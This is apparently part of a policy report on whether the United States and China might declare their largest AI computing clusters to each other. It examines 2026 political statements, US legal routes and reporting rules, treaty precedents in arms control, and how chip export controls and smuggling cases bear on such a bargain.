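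On 19 November Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (super intelligence, his term for AI), according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The White House press pool reported the phrase as "robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). "Globalist" would direct the objection at international rule-makers, while "robust" would also cover strict American rules. "Globalist" is more likely, because Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also has it and Trump had used the word at the UN. In both versions he also opposed "anything" that would control AI. That could include a cap on clusters, but declaring clusters to an international body would not control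 AI.

The next day he told reporters in Washington that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move, but Trump had said much the same in May, after a summit in Beijing. When reporters asked then what kind of guardrails he meant, he answered "Standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). He gave no details on either occasion. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting says Trump called for cooperation but describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's talk of guardrails is therefore about as weak a sign of a change in policy as Xi's phrase about human control.

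Trump's two November statements may simply be inconsistent, or he may object to rules made by large international bodies but be willing to make a deal directly with Xi. The administration signs international agreements when it can choose the partners. Four days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine friendly countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, Asianet Newsable reports.

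If that is right, Trump would object mainly to who receives a declaration. A new agency with a 15-member council, as in the If Anyone Builds It draft, is close to what Kratsios rejected. The MIRI draft's council of two is nearer to "the two of us", but that draft would also ban large training runs, which Trump would surely regard as stifling AI. Exchanging lists directly with Beijing, with no limits attached, would conflict least with what he has said, but there is no sign that he has considered it.

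### Three ways to bind the country

A president can commit the United States to an international agreement in three main ways.

| Route | Who has to approve it | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting, so 67 if all 100 vote | By withdrawing as the treaty's terms allow |
| Agreement approved by ordinary law | Majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | By withdrawing, though a law passed to carry it out stays until Congress repeals it |
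| Executive agreement | The president alone | By dropping it |

A treaty would need support from both parties. If Democrats held 52 Senate seats and all of them voted yes, 15 Republicans would still have to join them.

A duty to declare clusters might not need a vote in Congress. *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a chapter of the U.S. Code of federal laws, bars the government from using arms control legislation or any other Act to commit the country to reducing or limiting its armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless it does so by treaty or Congress authorises the commitment with new legislation. The chapter defines arms control to include verification and inspection, but the ban covers only reductions and limits, so it probably would not apply to a declaration. A cap on clusters would be a harder case, because lawyers would have to decide whether a data centre counts as an armament,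 which seems doubtful for a commercial one.

A narrow agreement is legally much easier than an ambitious one. A president could accept a duty to declare clusters by signing an executive agreement, though federal law would require the administration to send Congress the text, in secret if necessary.

China would know that Trump's successor could drop an executive agreement the day Trump's term ends in January 2029. A treaty would be only slightly more secure, since Trump's first administration withdrew from two arms control treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). China could not take back a list it had already sent, so it would have to consider what a hostile administration in 2029 might do with it. American officials would have similar worries about Beijing.

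On-site inspection would raise another legal problem, because foreign inspectors would be entering private property. The Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so they would need the owner's consent or a warrant, and Congress would probably have to pass a law setting out how they could get a warrant. An executive agreement could commit the United States to sending a list of its largest clusters, but it probably couldn't force a company such as Meta to admit inspectors.

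### The reports that Washington used to require

Before the United States could declare its clusters to anyone, their owners would have to declare them to the federal government. A presidential order required this for more than a year.

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. Owners would therefore declare individual sites to their own government. The department sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024). This was 88 days after the order, compared with the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for a full register. But the survey went only to companies that officials had identified as developing leading models or planning to, so it could have missed a company that owned a very large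 cluster and rented it out.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would have had to report large clusters and training runs, including any planned for the next six months. Officials would then have sent more detailed questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

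The rule would have covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Using the figure for the H100 from Scher and colleagues, that is about 101,000 H100-equivalents:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000

However, the proposal doesn't specify the length of the numbers, and an H100 does about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If 8-bit operations were counted, the threshold would be nearer 50,000 chips.

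The choice between 16 and 8 bits would matter a great deal if negotiators borrowed the American threshold for an agreement with China. Abilene, with about a million H100-equivalents, is far above the threshold either way. Huawei's site at Horinger, with about 81,000, would be below it at 16 bits and might be above it at 8. At 16 bits, the United States could end up declaring many sites and China very few, which senators would notice.

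The proposed rule would have taken companies little time to follow. The Commerce Department estimated that at most 15 companies were above its thresholds and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That is about 330 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly eight weeks' work for one person. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours, which is still trivial for firms of that size. More companies would probably be above the thresholds now, because clusters have grown so much.

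Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. The government may still have the survey answers from 2024, but they are far out of date.

A president could probably require the reports again without asking Congress. The proposed rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies and inspect their premises to ensure industry can support national defence. Congress has to renew the Act from time to time, and this power would lapse if it did not.

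The same Act makes it harder to pass the information on. Commerce promised to treat the reports as confidential business information, which the Act forbids officials to disclose unless the president determines that withholding it would be "contrary to the national defense". A president would have to make that determination before sending a site list to Beijing or an international body, and companies might challenge it in court. A national total would be easier to defend because it wouldn't identify any company. But if only a handful of companies owned nearly all the capacity, each could subtract its own share and estimate its rivals' fairly well.

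Commerce's rule was also written for companies and private individuals, so the armed forces and intelligence agencies would have to count their own clusters separately.

State laws don't fill the gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York has adopted a similar law. Both laws cover models and their developers, but don't require anyone to report a cluster's size or location. Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it, according to Common Dreams.

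The United States now requires more of some foreign data centres than of domestic ones. Under a chip rule from November 2026, foreign data centres that serve customers in China must identify their end users before they can get American chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*.

### Factions in the administration

Trump's cabinet is divided over selling chips to China, not over sharing information. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wanted tighter controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for a lighter approach and lost when the November rule came out, just before Trump flew to Asia. Trump described the two views to reporters as "you don't want to insult China" and "do what you have to do", and said neither was wrong or right.

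Bessent is both the leading hawk on chips and the official who discusses AI safety with the Chinese. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent treats reducing AI risks with Beijing as a priority, but not at the expense of limits on chip exports. Bessent could be more interested in a register than his reputation suggests, since Chinese figures by chip type would help him judge the controls he fought for. But he would have to offer an American list in return.

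Lutnick matters for a more practical reason. His department ran the 2024 survey and would probably collect the data again.

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told Mitchell (*Hegseth*, 2026) that "you wanna be able to set guardrails" but that the United States also wants to keep its advantage, which he called a "competing tension". The lead in commercial capacity is already public, so he would have most reason to object if military clusters had to be declared.

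Some experts outside the government would advise against any deal of this kind. McGuire, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that Washington should keep the talks narrow while putting maximum pressure on China through export controls. If he is right, a Chinese register would be full of omissions. His argument is weaker against a list of large sites that satellites and inspectors can check than against an agreement that relies on trust.

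### Companies, employees and the accord

The companies have moved further than the administration. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for AI companies to let in outside evaluators and coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate.

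Amodei was more specific at the UN Security Council that month. According to Roytburg, he proposed that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Verification would need something like a register, but he put it after the first agreements, so even the American executive most open to it isn't asking for a declaration now. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for quick, shared reporting of incidents, which would not reveal the size of clusters.

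Roytburg also points out that the industry is divided. A few rich companies could comply most easily with a safety regime that required extensive testing and verification, and Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI. A duty to declare very large clusters would avoid most of this objection, because small companies don't own any.

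Trump answered the companies with an accord, which he signed at the end of September with six chief executives: Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report, describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety auditors, though it leaves regulation possible. Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing".

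The accord would contribute little to a register of clusters. Its auditors assess safety, press accounts mention no duty to report clusters, and a company can stop complying at any time. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own many of the largest data centres, aren't among the six companies in the accord. This matters because the companies that have spoken most about verification often rent their data centres. At Abilene, for example, Oracle rather than OpenAI would have to file the ownership declaration.

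Companies would probably mind reporting the size of sites they have already announced much less than naming tenants or revealing plans for expansion. The 2024 proposal would have required them to report plans six months ahead. An annual list of working sites would be better for a company that cared about secrecy.

Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, American companies' future clusters would be in the United States, and it would matter less whether an agreement counted clusters by location or by owner.

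### Voters

Polls show that Americans are worried about AI, but not whether they would support declaring the largest clusters to an international body. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said that AI had been developing "too fast". WPXI reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Someone who holds both views might welcome a declaration as a step towards control, or might strongly object to sending Beijing the addresses of American data centres. Poll results on a declaration would probably depend mostly on how the question was worded.

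A new advocacy group, Irreplaceable, has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement called for a mutual, verifiable freeze, and a mutual halt on AI would likewise require each country to know where the other's clusters were. If the campaign grows, it could create more demand for a register of clusters than any direct argument for one.

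Data centres themselves have also become an issue. KJZZ reports that midterm voters in both parties opposed their unlimited growth, and local communities complain about noise and pollution. Trump responded that communities should make the companies pay but shouldn't shut them out.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation whose goals included preventing a surge in electricity costs. Congress could pursue that goal by requiring large data centres to report their power use. The reports would give Washington much of the information a register needs, just as energy approvals give Beijing its best record of data centre sites. Senators could vote for the requirement without mentioning China, though nobody seems to have proposed it as a step towards a treaty.

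### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027. They are more interested in AI rules than the outgoing Republican majority, but they are not soft on China. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip exports (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In November a spy scandal at Nvidia, in which China denies any involvement, gave members of both parties another reason to distrust it.

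Seventeen senators, about a quarter of the votes a treaty needs, wrote to Trump before the September summit, asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on frontier AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they wanted the talks to cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that all 17 were Democrats and that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause. They did not ask for a register of AI clusters, though senators who want verification would soon consider one.

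A few Republicans are open to rules. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that John Thune, who led the Republican majority in the Senate, said guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me". Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, called for a global solution that included China. CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* reports that he also said American companies couldn't accept limits that Chinese companies didn't. That is an argument for a reciprocal agreement, but Fitzpatrick lost his seat in November.

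The new majority has not agreed on a plan. The leading proposals WPXI lists are federal safety standards, independent evaluation of models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules for risky models. None would require anyone to report clusters. Lawmakers also haven't settled whether federal rules should override state rules.

Congress could require cluster reports, perhaps in the annual defence bill, which lawmakers of both parties already want to use for chip restrictions. Trump could veto a separate bill, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. In the Senate that is 67 votes, the same number needed to approve a treaty. He would find it harder to veto the whole defence bill over one reporting clause.

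Congress cannot make Trump negotiate with Xi, though, and until January 2029 any agreement with China depends on him wanting one. If he did, he might have a better chance of getting it through the Senate than a Democratic president would. The Democrats who wrote to him in September would find it awkward to oppose a verified agreement, and some Republicans who would reject a Democrat's deal with Beijing would probably accept his.

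## How has each country treated declaration duties in earlier treaties?

A government's treaties are better evidence of what it will accept than its speeches. Since the 1980s the United States and China have both had to decide whether to report weapons, factories and laboratories to foreigners. Each has agreed several times and refused at least once.

### Chemical weapons: what Congress added

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires every member to declare its stocks, its former weapons plants, and ordinary factories that handle the riskier chemicals. Inspectors based in The Hague check the declarations. Members can also request challenge inspections of suspected sites. The United States proposed such inspections in 1984, with no right of refusal.

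Congress then passed a 1998 law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, that lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides "may pose a threat" to national security. If the owner of a site doesn't consent to a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The U.S. Code also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, and an FBI agent accompanies most inspection teams.

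Another clause exempted more factories from reporting. American officials and companies had informally agreed with other governments that factories could ignore certain chemicals in mixtures of less than 30%. Congress raised the figure to 80%, so a plant working with a 50% mixture no longer had to declare it. A legislature could similarly shrink a register of AI clusters by changing how officials measure a chip's speed, even if it kept the same reporting threshold.

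The chemical companies hadn't asked for these exemptions. Smithson's 1999 essay *Still Rudderless* reports that their trade association had helped design the inspection system and called its burdens reasonable. The ban on exporting samples began as a Senate condition. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* had urged senators to reject the treaty, arguing that inspections would be costly for companies and that the ban on chemical weapons couldn't be verified with certainty. The AI companies' recent support for outside evaluators may therefore be a poor guide to the conditions Congress would attach to a treaty on clusters.

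The United States declared its military chemical sites first and its industrial ones only in 2000, about three years late. Congress took a year and a half to pass the law, and then federal agencies argued over who would carry it out. Smithson reports that China, France, Germany and Italy threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the American industry declaration arrived.

American officials also refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, citing safety. They privately admitted that weighing would reveal errors, because the declaration gave the amount each container was meant to hold and some held less. Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments almost word for word to limit the marking and sampling of their own munitions. Smithson was campaigning for a change of policy and her account relies partly on anonymous interviews, but the text of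 the law confirms the president's veto and the rule on samples. An AI declaration could easily contain the same kind of error as the container figures if a government gave the number of chips a data centre was designed for when many racks were still empty.

The treaty still achieved its main purpose in the United States, which destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. No member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so the president's veto remains untested.

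### Nuclear sites and biological laboratories

The United States has no obligation to admit IAEA inspectors, because it is a nuclear-weapon state under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It volunteered its civilian sites for inspection partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections wouldn't put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. In 1998 it signed an additional protocol, which requires wider declarations covering research and manufacturing as well as nuclear material. The American version excludes activities of "direct national security significance" and any places and information connected with them, and the US government alone decides what qualifies. Even with that exclusion, the protocol did not come into force until January 2009.

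In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the treaty's members had been negotiating since 1995. The protocol would have required them to declare biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories, and to accept visits. The American negotiator said that changing the wording wouldn't make the draft acceptable. The administration argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats, because a weapons programme can fit inside an ordinary laboratory, and would expose biodefence work and company secrets.

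The first part of that argument is weak for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which is hard to hide, but much stronger for a cluster of 16. American policy on biological weapons may also be changing. Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, though he gave no details.

### Exchanging missile data with Moscow

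The United States has disclosed far more to Russia than to any international agency. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each side told the other how many of these weapons it had at each base. Every missile had its own identifying number, and each government had to report when missiles moved. Each country could also inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year.

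The US Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Under the treaty, the United States and Russia made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. They published some totals but kept much of the site data between themselves.

New START did not exempt military sites, since it was about weapons. Its duties were equal, though, and it gave the United States information about Russian forces that satellites couldn't supply, such as the number of warheads on a particular missile. The United States stopped sending its own data in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation. If either the United States or China stopped reporting its clusters, the other would probably stop too.

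### What China has declared

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 as an original member. It declared former weapons plants, reports every year on its chemical industry, one of the world's largest, and by its own count has received hundreds of inspections. Beijing also badly wanted one of the treaty's terms, which obliges Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical shells its army left in China in 1945.

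American officials don't fully trust the Chinese declarations. The State Department has said it can't certify that China is meeting its obligations, citing research on drugs and toxins that could be used as weapons. But China has let foreign inspectors into commercial plants for more than 25 years.

China's nuclear commitments are narrower. Under an agreement in force since 1989, China offers the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses a few to inspect. The agreement excludes military sites, and China can take facilities off the list. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an additional protocol into force, but the protocol mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

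China also used to report its stock of civilian plutonium each year under voluntary guidelines that nine countries adopted in 1997. The last figure it reported, about 41 kilograms, was for the end of 2016. It then stopped reporting while it was building reprocessing plants and reactors that could produce much more plutonium, some of it potentially useful for weapons. This is probably the closest precedent for AI clusters, because the material was civilian but had military value, no treaty required the reports, and they ended when the stock was about to become significant.

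Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also promise to submit annual reports on their laboratories, biodefence work and past weapons programmes. Only about half do so in a typical year. China does, but it hasn't made its reports public, and nobody has a right to check them. The United States says that China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s and never declared it. China denies having had one. Beijing has also called for a binding verification protocol for years, though it risks little by doing so while Washington opposes one.

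China has agreed at least once to exchange information about conventional military forces. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit troops within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, exchange data on them and allow inspections. All the parties had forces facing each other there, and the agreement did not cover China's forces elsewhere.

### Why China won't count its warheads

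China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon put it in the low 600s in 2024, when the United States gave its own stockpile as 3,748 warheads. Chinese officials argue that the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger, have "special and primary responsibilities" to reduce them first, a phrase quoted in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. They add that intentions matter more than numbers, and point to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

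The argument behind this is that transparency harms the weaker side. A small arsenal deters an attack only if some of it would survive. Suppose a country has 200 missiles, and its rival knows where they all are and can destroy 95% of them, leaving ten. If the rival suspects that there may be another 100 it hasn't found, it has to allow for 110 survivors, which makes a first strike look far more dangerous. Secrecy therefore gives the weaker country some of the protection that the stronger one gets from having more missiles.

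Secrecy has become less effective, however. In 2021 private researchers using satellite images found more than 200 new missile silos under construction in China, but they couldn't tell how many would hold missiles. This uncertainty may deter an attacker, but it also encourages a rival to plan for the worst.

The argument applies less well to computing power. A hidden data centre can't retaliate, so hiding one doesn't deter an attack on the others, though it might preserve part of a country's capacity. Beijing may still feel the inequality in much the same way, since the United States has about six times as many warheads as China and, by Epoch AI's count, about seven times as much AI computing capacity.

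### From New START to Shenzhen

In November 2023 American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control. The American side asked for more openness about China's arsenal and for steps to reduce the risk of war, but made little progress. In July 2024 China suspended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. A register of AI clusters would need regular updates for years, and the same dispute could interrupt them even if both governments were satisfied with the register.

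New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises Trump for turning down Russian President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits during negotiations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new era of arms control that included China, but no such negotiations had begun by December. Some older arrangements between Washington and Moscow for reducing nuclear risk remain in operation.

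Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a declaration that Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

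The declaration commits China to very little. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The United States, China and Russia had been discussing nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

In one possible sign of movement, Xi's published statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. If his account is right, China still holds to the condition and has put a number on it. A cut of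 that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, well over twice the Pentagon's 2024 estimate for China.

China has been more willing to share information when it isn't obliged to. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that China warned the United States and others before testing submarine-launched missiles in 2024 and 2026, although China rejects calls for any new agreement on such warnings. It already has such an agreement with Russia.

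### When each side accepted

The table compares eight cases by whether a government could protect its military sites, whether the duties were equal or covered civilian activity, and whether the government stood to gain from a rival's compliance.

| Case | Could it shield military sites? | Equal or civilian? | Gain from others' compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: chemical weapons | Partly, under its own law | Equal | Large, mainly from Russia | Joined 1997, industry report late |
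| US: nuclear safeguards protocol | Yes | Civilian | Indirect | In force 2009 |
| US: biological protocol | Too little, it thought | Equal | Little, it thought | Rejected 2001 |
| US: New START | No | Equal | Large | Data exchanged until 2023 |
| China: chemical weapons | Partly | Equal | Large, from Japan | Joined 1997 |
| China: nuclear safeguards | Yes | Civilian | Little | In force 1989 |
| China: biological reports | Yes, nobody checks | Equal | Little | Reports each year |
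| China: size of nuclear arsenal | No | Unequal, in its view | Little | Refuses |

An exemption or a large gain seems to have been enough for each government to accept declaration duties that were equal or civilian. New START had no exemption, but it gave Washington a lot of information about Russia. Each government refused when it had neither an exemption nor a large gain. Eight cases can't establish a rule, and a government's gains are easier to see once its decision is known. China's plutonium reports also show that an arrangement can meet these conditions at first and later stop meeting them.

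### Do AI clusters fit?

Companies own most of the largest clusters in both countries, so a register of them would resemble the chemical industry declarations that both countries already make. Harack and colleagues judge that AI agreements are roughly as verifiable as the earlier agreements they resemble on similarly sensitive technology, such as civilian nuclear energy. A plain count of chips would be similar to the accounting of nuclear material.

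A commercial cluster can do military work without any visible change. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes. Both governments would therefore want an exemption, and it would have to cover either particular buildings or particular uses. Exempting buildings is simpler, but then a government could move its most important project into an exempt building.

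Such an exemption matters less in nuclear safeguards, because everyone knows that the United States and China have nuclear weapons and inspectors don't need to look for bombs there. With AI, the exempt clusters could be the ones a rival most wants to know about. An allowance of 100,000 H100-equivalents for each government would be under 4% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for China, but a cluster of that size could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of two states. That is about 77 times the limit that PauseAI proposes for a training run. A smaller allowance would be safer for the rival, but it would appeal less to the armed forces.

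The United States would have good reason to want China's declaration, because it can't count Chinese chips from outside the country. As with the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress might approve a register but let the president refuse inspections, and officials might struggle to report on time. China would notice, as it did with the chemical treaty in 1999.

Beijing would learn less from declarations, because the size of most large American clusters is already public, as the number of American warheads was. It would most like to have the figures for military and intelligence clusters, which Washington would be most determined to exempt. If Washington got that exemption, Beijing would have little reason to declare its own clusters in exchange for information and would probably ask for something else.

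## Would chip export controls have to be part of the bargain?

Beijing's obvious request would be easier access to advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, and Daniel Remler told the Los Angeles Times that these limits are the key obstacle to China's progress in AI. American officials say the controls aren't negotiable, but Remler is sure the Chinese will bring them up. Even if nobody raised the issue, the controls would affect a declaration, because an honest list of Chinese clusters would show where restricted chips had ended up.

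### What the lists would reveal

The best American chip that China can buy legally is Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A newer Blackwell chip in a mainland data centre would therefore almost certainly be there in breach of American export law, and a register that listed chips by type would reveal its presence. If the register also included serial numbers, as the MIRI draft proposes where possible, investigators could ask Nvidia who first bought each chip.

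Beijing probably worries more about supply than about prosecutions, because American courts can do little to a company in Hangzhou. Washington could close the smuggling route by blacklisting the middlemen. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is nearly a quarter of ChinaTalk's central figure for everything Chinese firms could use in April. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard, told the Los Angeles Times she doubted that China would want a discussion that "jeopardizes any supply networks it has built over the years".

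An American list would show Beijing how many of the newest chips one American company can put into a single project, and so how much the controls are holding Chinese companies back, but much of that is already public. China's total matters more in a negotiation over chips. The United States had licensed nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, they would add 49% to a Chinese total of 1.8 million, but only 18% to a total of 4.8 million. Beijing can find out which total is closer and Washington can't, so Beijing can better judge what a licence is worth, an advantage it would lose by declaring its clusters.

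### What China can buy or rent

| How a Chinese company might get American chips | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s | Needs an American licence and carries a 25% charge; Beijing admits few; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Buy Blackwells or anything newer | No licences |
| Rent chips in another country | Suppliers to the data centre need a licence above a low threshold |
| Rent them only to recommend products or content | Exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement |
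| Rent chips inside the United States | Outside the new rule |

Washington began reviewing H200 applications one by one in January. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips. Tencent got permission for all 150,000 it wanted, while Alibaba got 75,000 of about 950,000.

Beijing's controls then became tighter than Washington's. Beijing approved the first deliveries in August under its own import licences, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026),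 a Reuters report. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping without giving a reason.

Those two figures are hard to reconcile. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so $2.4 billion would buy roughly 77,000 chips, and Nvidia sold China even less in the previous quarter. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or 600,000 is too high. A declaration rule would have to specify who reports chips not yet booked as sales.

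The remote-access rule of 16 November deals with renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued it, but BIS (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It took effect on 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That unit multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts an H100 at 15,832 units, so the threshold is

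12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Sellers must also find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the centre won't tell them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS also claims that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, in cases where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments contestable, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law gives BIS authority for the whole rule. While these questions remain open, a Chinese declaration that included the rented clusters in Johor could give BIS evidence against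 the companies that run them.

### Megaspeed

The smuggling case that matters most to Congress involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials have investigated it since 2024 on suspicion of sending some of them to China. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission to ship to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations over server purchases.

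The case became a political crisis in November because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with Megaspeed's former head, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies this. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 1 December he testified in private to two House committees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican majority's account, says he couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Press reports differ on what he admitted. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that he conceded that Nvidia chips had reached China. But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Representative Gregory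 Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang accepted only that some American AI chips had reached China, without specifically saying Nvidia's.

Nvidia's records should show what it sold to Megaspeed. They can't show where the chips went next, which a Chinese register could.

### Should Washington trade the controls?

American experts were already arguing about whether to bargain over chip export controls in May 2026, when the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. The news site Domino Theory summarised the dispute. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and says that since they didn't stop China from building powerful AI, Washington should be willing to compromise on them.

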